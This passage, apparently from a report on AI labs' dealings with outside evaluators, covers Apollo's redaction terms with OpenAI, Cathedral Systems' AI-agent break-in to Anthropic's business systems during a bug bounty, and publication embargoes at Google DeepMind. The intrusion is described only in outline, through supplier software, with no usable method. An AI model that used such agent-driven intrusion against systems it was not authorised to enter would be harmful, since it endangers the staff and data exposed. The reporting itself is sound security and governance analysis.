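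OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

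This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip and may protect the engineer from being identified. But it is weakest when employees know about a problem that the company's records don't show, which is when outside scrutiny is most useful.

OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge it and other AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise and suspects the company is backing away from it. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so it could still grant wider access when the pilot ends. As of late November, it had not kept the pledge.

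### Cathedral Systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

Cathedral Systems had no such agreement when it entered Anthropic's systems in October. It was taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents that found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

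Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. The controls protecting the weights apparently held, but the break-in tested them only indirectly, through ordinary office systems.

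Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a Washington Post report. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its work with outside software suppliers better.

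A bug bounty can work with less intrusion. The Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's private code repository proved their access by proposing a change to the code, and did not explore sensitive information, according to Rai. Stopping there exposes fewer secrets but may not show how much a thief could get. Anthropic's researchers, whose messages about advanced models were among those exposed, had no say in how far the testing went.

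Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Staff presumably had to work without them, but Anthropic has not said for how long or whether this delayed any research.

OpenAI named Cathedral as a security partner on November 3, in a post that Mediafax reprints. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's teams and use its models to find weaknesses, test protections and assess fixes. OpenAI gets the skills that Cathedral had just demonstrated, and can agree with Cathedral in advance on what the testers may open.

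The partnership could also expose Anthropic's secrets to its main rival. Cathedral had read internal messages about Anthropic's models only weeks before it agreed to work with that rival. None of the reports suggests that Cathedral passed anything on, and a security company that did so would soon lose its clients. Using separate teams and promptly deleting any copied data would reduce the risk. Without those safeguards, Anthropic has to trust people it has accused of breaking its rules to keep what they read confidential.

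### Review before publication

Labs also decide what their own researchers can publish, and those decisions also bind outside co-authors. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting of research papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing.

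A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes were meant to help researchers, who were frustrated at spending time on papers the company would never approve. Refusing a paper early is better than refusing it late, but it doesn't help researchers who have already done the work on papers that are then embargoed.

A six-month publication embargo can hurt an academic more than an employee. Suppose a doctoral student finishes a paper with Google DeepMind in March and starts looking for a job in June. Employers can't read the student's best work until the embargo ends in September. If there is an 8 percent chance each month that another group publishes the same result, the chance of this happening before the embargo ends is about 39 percent. In that case, the lab would lose the credit for a result that the embargo had done little to keep secret.

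Former researchers also told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Security is a plausible reason to withhold the ideas, but withholding poor results only protects the company's reputation. Its customers are the people most likely to benefit from seeing those results.

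Outsiders can rarely tell why a lab withheld a result, since a reviewer can describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive. Apollo's terms with OpenAI address this by ruling out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. METR can tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. But when a lab blocks an employee's paper, the public may never learn that the paper existed.

Researchers usually ask for comments on a draft before they submit it, so publication review can't cover everything they share. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner after he sent a document to three outside researchers, which gives employees a reason to ask permission before sharing even a draft. Outside readers may then see the work too late for their comments to change the experiment.

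Academics have the most bargaining power before a project starts. They can ask the lab for a limit on how long it can delay publication, a named person who will decide, and the right to state in the paper that the lab removed something. Anthropic and OpenAI have now accepted versions of that last term for some of their evaluators, so they would find it harder to call a co-author's request for it unreasonable.
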